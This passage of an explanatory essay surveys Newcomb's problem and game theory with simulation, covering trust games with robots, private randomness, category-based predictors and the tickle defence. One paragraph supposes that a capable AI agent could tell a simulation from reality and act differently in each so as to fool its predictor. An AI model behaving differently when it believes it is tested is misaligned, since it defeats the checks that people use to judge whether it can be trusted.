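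Now suppose that Alice can pay $2,000 to learn what the robot will do. She can't simulate every time, because if she did, Bob would always send a cooperative robot and she could save the fee by trusting him blindly. If she always trusted him blindly, he would send a robot that defects. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only his or her own. Let d be the probability that Bob sends a defecting robot. Alice is indifferent between simulating and trusting blindly when the fee equals the loss that simulating would prevent:

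$2,000 = d × $100,000.

So Bob defects 2% of the time. He is indifferent when the $20,000 he earns by cooperating equals his average gain from defecting, which is $100,000 times the probability that Alice trusts him blindly. She therefore trusts him blindly 20% of the time and simulates him the other 80%. On average Alice gains $17,600 and Bob gains $20,000. A lower fee would make Bob defect less often but would not make Alice simulate him more often.

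Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove a general result of this kind. It covers every game in which both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the simulated player could publicly commit to an action. If simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, the game has an equilibrium with simulation in which both players do better than in any ordinary one. The proof assumes that when several responses are equally good for the simulator, they are also equally good for the other player.

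In a game where one player's gain is always the other's loss, simulation can only help the simulator. In other games, it can hurt both players. In one of their examples, two people could start a successful business, and one of them would protect his profits with a password. If his partner can simulate him, she can learn the password and steal the money. He foresees this and never joins. They also prove that finding out whether simulation helps is computationally hard in general. For typical payoffs and a low enough fee, though, finding all the equilibria takes time proportional to the size of the payoff table.

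### What happens when the robot has a private coin

The trust game changes if Alice can learn only the odds of each move the robot might make. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, suppose that the robot has a source of randomness she can't predict. If it played rock-paper-scissors by choosing each move with probability one third, she would learn nothing useful by simulating it.

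Suppose Bob sends a robot that cooperates with probability r. Once Alice has simulated it and paid the fee, trusting it is worth

$20,000 × r − $100,000 × (1 − r),

which is positive when r is above 83.3%. She would have to find r at 85% to recover her $2,000. But by the time she sees r she has already spent the money, so she will trust any robot above 83.3%. Bob therefore has no reason to send one that cooperates more often than that. At 83.3%, trusting the robot gains Alice nothing on average, and simulating it has cost her $2,000. She stops simulating, Bob goes back to robots that always defect, and Alice walks out.

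Private randomness hurts both players here. Compared with the equilibrium in which simulation reveals the robot's exact action, Alice misses out on an average gain of $17,600 and Bob misses out on $20,000. Bob would be better off if he could show Alice that his robot had no coin.

His robot stays just above a threshold, like the chooser who takes one box 51% of the time. That trick can work in Newcomb's problem because the predictor applies its rule no matter what it loses. But Alice loses when the robot exploits her, so she can refuse to play.

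Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation never produces an equilibrium better for both players if the simulated player sees the simulator's move before making his own. He can then punish every other move so harshly that she makes the one he wants, even if it gives her no more than she could have guaranteed herself anyway. She therefore has no reason to give up anything for a simulation.

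Simulation can help again if Alice has a good alternative to full trust. Suppose she can also trust Bob partially, without the robot knowing which kind of trust she has chosen. Under partial trust, Alice and Bob each gain $10,000 if the robot cooperates, and it steals only $25,000 if it defects. Alice then prefers full trust only if r is at least 75/85, or about 88.2%. Bob earns much more from full trust, so he keeps r at or above 88.2%. At that level, trusting the robot fully is worth about $5,900 to Alice before the fee, so simulating can be worth the fee.

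There is then an equilibrium in which Bob sends the 88.2% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always defects the other 8%. Alice simulates about 31% of the time and otherwise trusts him partially without looking. The average gains in the four versions are:

| What Alice can do | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Trust or walk out, with no simulation | $0 | $0 |
| Pay $2,000 to learn the robot's exact action | $17,600 | $20,000 |
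| Pay $2,000 to learn only its odds | $0 | $0 |
| Pay $2,000 to learn its odds, with partial trust available | about $3,400 | about $17,200 |

The second and fourth rows show the equilibrium in which simulation helps. Both versions also have one in which Alice simply walks out.

A private coin can also make cooperation possible. If the business partner in the password example chooses his password at random and the other partner can learn only the odds of each choice, the money is safe and he can join the business. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues build on this example to prove that in some games, learning the odds can benefit both players when learning the exact action would not.

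All these results depend on the simulation being accurate. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer note that someone could hand over false source code or change the code afterwards, and that a capable AI agent might tell a simulation from the real situation. A program that could tell the difference could take one box in the simulation and both in reality, which would be a better way to fool its predictor than a coin or extra computing power.

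### Whether a theory should rely on private randomness

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) explain in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* why their theory of choice for programs doesn't assume that every program has a coin whose tosses nobody else can predict. Their example is a choice between an option that always pays ½ and another that pays 1 if the program's code would choose the first option, and 0 otherwise. A program that always knew what each option would pay and took the better one would contradict itself, because if it knew it would take the first option, it would prefer the second, and vice versa.

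Their theory avoids the contradiction by describing how a program learns over many decisions. Each hypothesis the program considers recommends an option and predicts a reward. If a hypothesis keeps predicting more than the program expects to get, the program must keep testing it, and can reject it only if the rewards in those tests fall far enough short of its predictions. The program's own expectations must also not be too high on average. One way to meet these conditions is to hold an auction in which each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, up to a limit set by its past performance. The program follows the winner, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so hypotheses that predict too much run out of money.

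In the example, the hypothesis "take the first option and get ½" is always right, so the program learns to take that option almost every time. By similar reasoning, it learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem, because it finds the box full whenever it tests one-boxing. The learning programs that Bell and colleagues studied ended up taking both boxes, but their predictor responded to their odds of choosing each option.

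A common alternative is to minimise regret, the difference between what a program earned and what it could have earned with other choices. In the example with ½, no program can keep its regret low unless it has randomness that the environment can't predict. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial agents almost always have such randomness in practice. To predict one exactly, an adversary would need to know its code, the precise state of its machine and any unpredictable input, such as a video stream. Still, they think it odd for a theory of rational choice to depend on this practical fact, since one can imagine a program without such randomness.

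They also show that minimising regret can be a mistake even for a program with a private coin. In their version of Newcomb's problem, p is the probability that the program takes the first option. That option pays ¼ + p/2, and the second always pays p/4 more. The program's average reward is

¼ + p/2 + p(1 − p)/4,

which rises from ¼ when p is 0 to ¾ when p is 1. Its regret is p²/4, which is lowest when p is 0. A program that minimises regret therefore always takes the second option and earns ¼, a third of what it would get by always taking the first.

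## From 2004 to 2026: people who expect to be exceptions to the predictor's record

Most people who face the boxes can't run the predictor's program, and under Nozick's rule they would lose the million if they tossed a coin. They may still suspect that the predictor's record with other people is a poor guide to how it will do with them. Someone might plan to change her mind after the predictor has examined her, or believe that hardly anyone else reasons as she does.

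### Changing one's mind after the examination

In 2004 the philosopher Simon Burgess divided Newcomb's problem into two stages. The first lasts until the predictor has gathered the information it will use. During that time a person can still influence whether the million goes into the box, and Burgess advised her to commit to one-boxing. In the second stage she no longer can, and he thought the evidence then clearly supports taking both boxes.

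Mackie's character from 1977 follows both pieces of advice, which together seem to yield $1,001,000. But a person who has already decided to switch isn't committed to one-boxing, as the first step requires, so the predictor is examining someone who intends to take both boxes.

Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, compares this to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make her ill for a day. She will get the money before it is time to drink and can keep it even if she doesn't. She has an excellent reason to intend to drink the toxin, but no reason to drink it. Burgess thinks the chooser in Newcomb's problem can be in the same position. But if she foresees at midnight that she will have no reason to drink the toxin, it is hard to see how she could intend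 to. Someone who doesn't think ahead might form the intention more easily.

A planner who can't form the intention may try to fake it. Against a predictor that recognises 90% of sincere one-boxers, she does better than a sincere one-boxer only if her box is full more than 89.9% of the time, which is almost as often as theirs. The contrarian with transparent boxes faces the same threshold.

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, argue that even a sincere person can't separate the choice from what came before it. They assume the predictor's success is no accident, so there must be signs of what a player will finally do. The predictor can detect these signs even if the player changes her mind several times and doesn't know they are there. On this view, the interview and the choice belong to one long process, which the predictor has already sampled.

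They compare the process to a golf swing. The ball is in the air before the golfer follows through, so the follow-through can't affect its flight. But a golfer who plans to stop at the moment of contact will keep hitting bad shots, because the plan spoils the first half of her swing. In the same way, they think, a player who plans to abandon one-boxing won't make the right impression on the predictor.

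Neal objects that people can reconsider their views and reach a different conclusion. The golf comparison is consistent with this. Planning to stop the swing after impact spoils the shot, but if a golfer swings normally and somebody grabs the club after the ball has gone, the shot is unaffected. Similarly, a person who sincerely intends to take one box may be persuaded by an argument in the deliberation room to take both. Unless the examination revealed how easily such arguments would persuade her, the predictor will probably have filled the box, and she will leave with $1,001,000. She has fooled the predictor, but she couldn't have planned to do it this way. People can also change their minds in the other direction, and a two-boxer who switches to one-boxing after the predictor has left the box empty gets nothing.

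### When the record applies to you

Someone who knows that she changes her mind unusually often has a reason to doubt that the predictor's record applies to her. Neal's condition that nothing she knows about herself should change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy, which he labels condition (k), rules out such reasons. In symbols, it requires that

Pr(forecast correct | she takes one box, and B) = Pr(forecast correct | she takes both, and B) = R.

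B stands for everything the chooser knows that could affect her judgement of how predictable she is. It includes the rules of the game, facts such as where she lives, and private matters, such as having hated a course in decision theory or felt an early inclination to take one box. Neal allows a small margin around R, since no real case would fit exactly. Ahmed similarly requires that a chooser have no evidence that relevantly distinguishes her from everyone else who faces the problem.

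A game show that Viger and colleagues invented breaks this condition. An oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time, interviews two contestants. The first, a single working parent, takes one box and wins the million. The second is a graduate student in philosophy, which is all Cassandra asks her about. After her classmates scoff at the first contestant for leaving $1,000 behind, she takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty.

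Viger and colleagues favour one-boxing, but Neal thinks the student was right to take both boxes. The student knows that Cassandra judged her only by her subject, and that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes. She can therefore work out before she chooses that the opaque box is empty, as if it were transparent, and that taking it alone would cost her $1,000.

Neal tries to repair the story by supposing that the student has just left military intelligence and has never heard what other philosophy students think. If she considers herself a typical philosophy student, her own choice is evidence of what most of them choose, and so of what Cassandra expected. But she may think her past makes her different. If one philosophy student in a hundred had a similar past, Cassandra could misjudge all the students with that past and still be right about 99% of philosophy students.

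### Prediction from categories

Neal describes a predictor that could use Cassandra's method with present-day technology. It might sort people by whether they were born in North America, have taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain larger than 1,300 cubic centimetres, which gives 16 categories. Height can help predict people's choices without influencing them if, for example, more of the shorter people are women, and women and men tend to choose differently.

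The predictor also has to know how often people in each category take one box. Their answers to a hypothetical question might not match what they would do with real money, so Neal's predictor stages fake Newcomb problems, with false evidence of its accuracy, and watches what people do. It changes the accuracy it claims until it finds a figure it can achieve.

Suppose that 80% of people are in a category where 5% take one box, and the other 20% are in a category where 55% do. If the predictor forecasts the more common choice in each category, its forecasts are correct for 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. It can make the two figures equal by forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of people in the larger one. Its forecasts are then correct for 77% of both one-boxers and two-boxers.

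Someone who knew these figures and her own category would know her chance of finding the box full. It would be 100% in the smaller category and 13.9% in the larger, whichever choice she made. EDT would then recommend taking both boxes, as CDT does. In the smaller category, the 45% who take both boxes all get $1,001,000. They fool the predictor without trying, because most people in their category take only one box.

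If she knew the figures but not her own category, her choice would be evidence about it. This could happen if the predictor sorted people by brain volume or by genes. A one-boxer has a 73.3% chance of being in the smaller category, so her chance of finding the box full is

0.733 × 1 + 0.267 × 0.139 = 0.77,

which is the predictor's overall accuracy. The record then applies to her exactly.

Shafir and Tversky's experiment with a pretended predictor gives some indication of how accurate a predictor could be by sorting people into categories. They later found a simple rule, based on people's answers to earlier questions, that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal points out that these figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on.

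Neal also describes a predictor with only one category, which makes the same forecast for everyone. It fills the box if most people take one box and leaves it empty otherwise. It is therefore right about everyone who makes the more common choice and wrong about everyone else. Participants know that either 70% or 30% of people take one box, and at first they consider the two equally likely. If a participant regards herself as typical and takes one box, the probability that most people do the same is

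(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7.

So she should be 70% confident that the box is full, although the predictor knows nothing about her in particular. Condition (k) holds because she thinks she is typical. If she thought her choice was unrelated to other people's choices, her choice would be no evidence about the box, and under EDT she should take both boxes.

### What members of a small group should expect

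Choosers know many things about themselves that a predictor using categories doesn't. Neal works out the effect in a simple case where the predictor uses two categories of equal size and is right 70% of the time. The chooser knows which category she is in. She also knows that she belongs to a group the predictor doesn't consider, such as people who get a headache while deliberating, and that this group makes up 20% of each category.

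She has no idea how often people with each combination of traits take one box, so she first treats every frequency from 0 to 100% as equally likely. She then rules out the combinations of frequencies that would make an accuracy of 70% impossible. Neal calculates that the predictor has about a 0.56 chance of being right about her, whichever choice she makes. For someone in the other 80%, the chance is about 0.73.

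The predictor bases its forecast on how her whole category behaves, and four fifths of that category lack her unusual trait. Her choice is evidence mainly about people who share the trait, so it is only weak evidence of the forecast. Her figure would be 0.66 if her group made up 40% of people instead of 20%. It would be 0.63 if the predictor used the 20% group as one of its two categories, because the forecast would then depend on how that group behaves.

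She gets back to 0.7 if she doesn't know how large her group is and has no reason to think it smaller than the other. Suppose she knows that one group contains 80% of people and the other 20%, but not which is which. Four people in five are in the larger group, so she has an 80% chance of being one of them. Her estimate is then

0.8 × 0.735 + 0.2 × 0.562 = 0.70.

Neal proves a more general result. If nothing in a person's prior beliefs distinguishes one group from another, she learns nothing about how predictable she is from knowing which group she is in. This won't reassure the former intelligence officer, who has good reason to think that few philosophy students share her past. It is more relevant to people who feel unusual because of something private, such as a headache or a train of thought, since they may have no idea how many others have had the same experience.

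### When being unusual changes the advice

A chooser who estimates that the predictor has only a 56% chance of being right about her may feel that she has escaped it, but EDT still advises her to take one box. Let R1 be the chance that the forecast is right if she takes one box, and R2 the chance that it is right if she takes both. EDT values her options as follows:

One-boxing: R1 × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: (1 − R2) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

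One-boxing is worth more only if R1 + R2 is greater than 1.001, that is, if the probability that the million is there is more than 0.1 percentage points higher when she takes one box than when she takes both.

| What she expects | R1 | R2 | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The predictor is as accurate with her as with others | 0.9 | 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| It can barely predict her | 0.56 | 0.56 | $560,000 | $441,000 |
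| It can't predict her at all | 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| It will probably expect one-boxing, whatever she does | 0.9 | 0.1 | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| It will probably expect two-boxing, whatever she does | 0.1 | 0.9 | $100,000 | $101,000 |

EDT recommends two-boxing only in the last three rows, where her choice is no evidence of what is in the box. Being hard to predict isn't enough to make EDT recommend two-boxing, because when R1 and R2 are equal, it recommends one-boxing as long as each exceeds 0.5005.

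One of the cases in Neal's tables comes closer to the threshold. A woman knows she is in the smaller of the predictor's two categories, which contains 20% of people. She starts out believing that people in both categories, especially the larger one, tend to take both boxes. If the predictor is still right about 70% of one-boxers, it probably forecasts one-boxing for most of her category. Her R1 is 0.769 and her R2 only 0.287, but they add up to 1.056, so one-boxing still has the higher expected payoff, $769,000 against $714,000. The sum doesn't fall below 1.001 in any case Neal tabulates.

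If she is right about the predictor, the fourth row of the table above describes an exploit, because taking both boxes earns her $901,000 on average, $1,000 more than steady one-boxers get. But if she is wrong and the predictor is 90% accurate with her too, two-boxing earns her $101,000 on average instead of $900,000, so she would be risking $799,000 to gain $1,000. Assuming that her choice doesn't affect how likely she thinks she is to be an exception, EDT recommends the gamble only if she is more than 99.87% sure that she is one. CDT recommends taking both boxes however sure she is.

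### "My argument is too unusual to be foreseen"

Neal imagines someone who, while deliberating, thinks of a seemingly clever and unusual argument for taking both boxes. The predictor knows only her category, so she doubts that it expected her to take both and left the opaque box empty.

But the predictor only has to foresee which of two choices she makes, not the argument that leads her to it. People who look for clever reasons to take both boxes may be common in her category, even if each of them finds a different reason. Neal adds that the predictor could use narrow categories in which apparently unusual traits are common. It could also keep its categories secret, which would give her less reason to think she is atypical.

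Many people share her conclusion. In *the obvious problem that no one can agree on*, a video released on the YouTube channel Veritasium in early 2026, Yost and Mebius mention a 2016 *Guardian* poll of more than 31,000 people in which 46.5% were two-boxers. Veritasium's own poll drew more than 24,000 responses, about a third of them from two-boxers. The plan to switch at the last second is familiar too. Readers of Gardner's column suggested it in the 1970s, and a speaker in the video calls it the only way to get both the million and the thousand. The reply in the video is that a 100% accurate predictor would make this impossible. A less accurate predictor could still look for signs of such a well-known plan.

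People can also be badly wrong about how common their views are. When Robert Stalnaker first heard of the problem, he thought nearly everyone would take both boxes, so a predictor could be about 90% accurate by always forecasting two-boxing. He later acknowledged he was wrong. Someone who thinks nobody shares her reasoning may be making the opposite mistake.

She could still be right, and then it matters how the predictor works. The video tells viewers that it "really doesn't matter who or what is making the prediction". That is reasonable for someone who already accepts that the record applies to her. One of the one-boxers in the video accepts this, and treats the computer's success with thousands of other people as enough evidence. But a predictor that used categories would miss a private change of mind that a detailed simulation might catch, even if both had the same record so far.

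The video's supercomputer makes its forecast before the chooser has heard of the problem, so she has no chance to pretend or to follow Burgess's advice to commit herself to one-boxing during the first stage. One answer in the video is that she should be the kind of person who keeps the commitments it would have been good to make, even if she never made them. This answer persuades a presenter who had called himself "a fervent two boxer". If he had changed his mind in front of the boxes, a computer that had judged him by his earlier views would have left him with an empty box.

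Henry Reich, who makes the MinutePhysics videos, published a response, *The Problem With Newcomb's Paradox*, which includes Piotrowski and Sładkowski's quantum version of the game among its references. He also recorded a longer conversation about the problem with Derek Muller of Veritasium.

### The tickle defence

A chooser who knows herself well may have enough reason to doubt that her choice is evidence about the box, even if she isn't unusual. Philosophers usually explain this with a medical example. In Ahmed's version, Susan would enjoy smoking. She believes that smoking doesn't cause cancer, but that a lesion tends to cause both cancer and smoking. Under EDT, it seems she shouldn't smoke, because smoking would be a sign that she has the lesion.

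Defenders of EDT reply that the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving, or "tickle". Once Susan notices the craving, she already has evidence that she has the lesion. Smoking gives her no further evidence, so she may as well smoke.

*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) explains how Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey applied the idea to Newcomb's problem. Eells assumed that whatever makes a rational person predictable works through her beliefs and desires. If she knows what they are, her choice is no further evidence about what is in the box. EDT then agrees with CDT that she should take both boxes.

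Suppose a predictor detects only people's first inclinations. Half of people lean towards one box and half towards both, and 10% of each half end up acting against their inclination. The predictor is then right 90% of the time about one-boxers and about two-boxers. But a woman who notices her own inclination knows whether the million is there, so according to EDT she should take both boxes either way. She gets $1,001,000 if she first leaned towards one box and $1,000 if she leaned towards both. Only someone who first leans towards one box can get the extra $1,000 on top of the million, and a person who already believes in the tickle defence probably leans towards both.

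Ahmed suggested that the participants in Shafir and Tversky's experiment thought the program detected their initial inclinations. Neal sees little reason to believe they did, but agrees that if they did, they weren't facing a genuine Newcomb problem, because their knowledge of their own inclinations would have violated condition (k).

In other cases, the defence requires extraordinary self-knowledge, enough to bring R1 + R2 down to 1.001 or less. If the million were still one percentage point more likely to be there when she took one box, EDT would favour one-boxing by $9,000.

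Brian Skyrms found another difficulty when he applied his model of step-by-step deliberation to a chooser who follows EDT. While she is undecided, her choice is strong evidence about what the opaque box contains, so she moves towards one-boxing. As she becomes surer of what she will do, her choice becomes weaker evidence. Before she is certain of one-boxing, the two options become equally valuable and she stops, "almost sure that one box is the way to go". She reaches two-boxing only if she starts close to it.

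Huttegger thinks she stops too soon. The two options have the same value at that point, but her choice is still evidence about the box, so she could learn more by examining her own attitudes. In his model, the link between her choice and the contents of the box weakens as she keeps doing this. She may move towards one-boxing at first, but she eventually becomes certain that she will take both boxes. The result depends on the assumption that reflection eventually removes the link completely. Huttegger accepts that EDT and CDT can still conflict when a person expects not to be fully effective as an agent.

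Neal suspects that the tickle defence is "too clever", and that people actually conclude that Susan should smoke by reasoning about causes. He also questions the assumption that a common cause must work through beliefs and desires, since it might instead affect which decision theory a person follows. He imagines a world in which everyone wants to smoke and knows that smoking is harmless. If smokers still get cancer more often, the lesion must be affecting how people reason. The people who have it don't feel a distinctive craving, so Susan gets evidence that she has the lesion only when she decides to smoke.

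Eells had ruled this out because he thought a common cause can't affect which decision rule a rational person uses. Neal answers that the long dispute over Newcomb's problem shows that careful people follow different decision rules and make mistakes for decades. His objection applies directly to Newcomb's problem itself, where everyone wants money and knows the rules of the game, so the predictor has to rely largely on differences in how people reason. A chooser who was still deciding between EDT and CDT couldn't take her theory into account before she chose, as someone who had long since settled on one could.

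Even when the tickle defence succeeds, it doesn't help a follower of EDT fool a predictor that understands how she deliberates, because the predictor can foresee that she will reason her way to taking both boxes. In one version of Huttegger's model, she finishes deliberating certain that she will take both and that the million isn't there.
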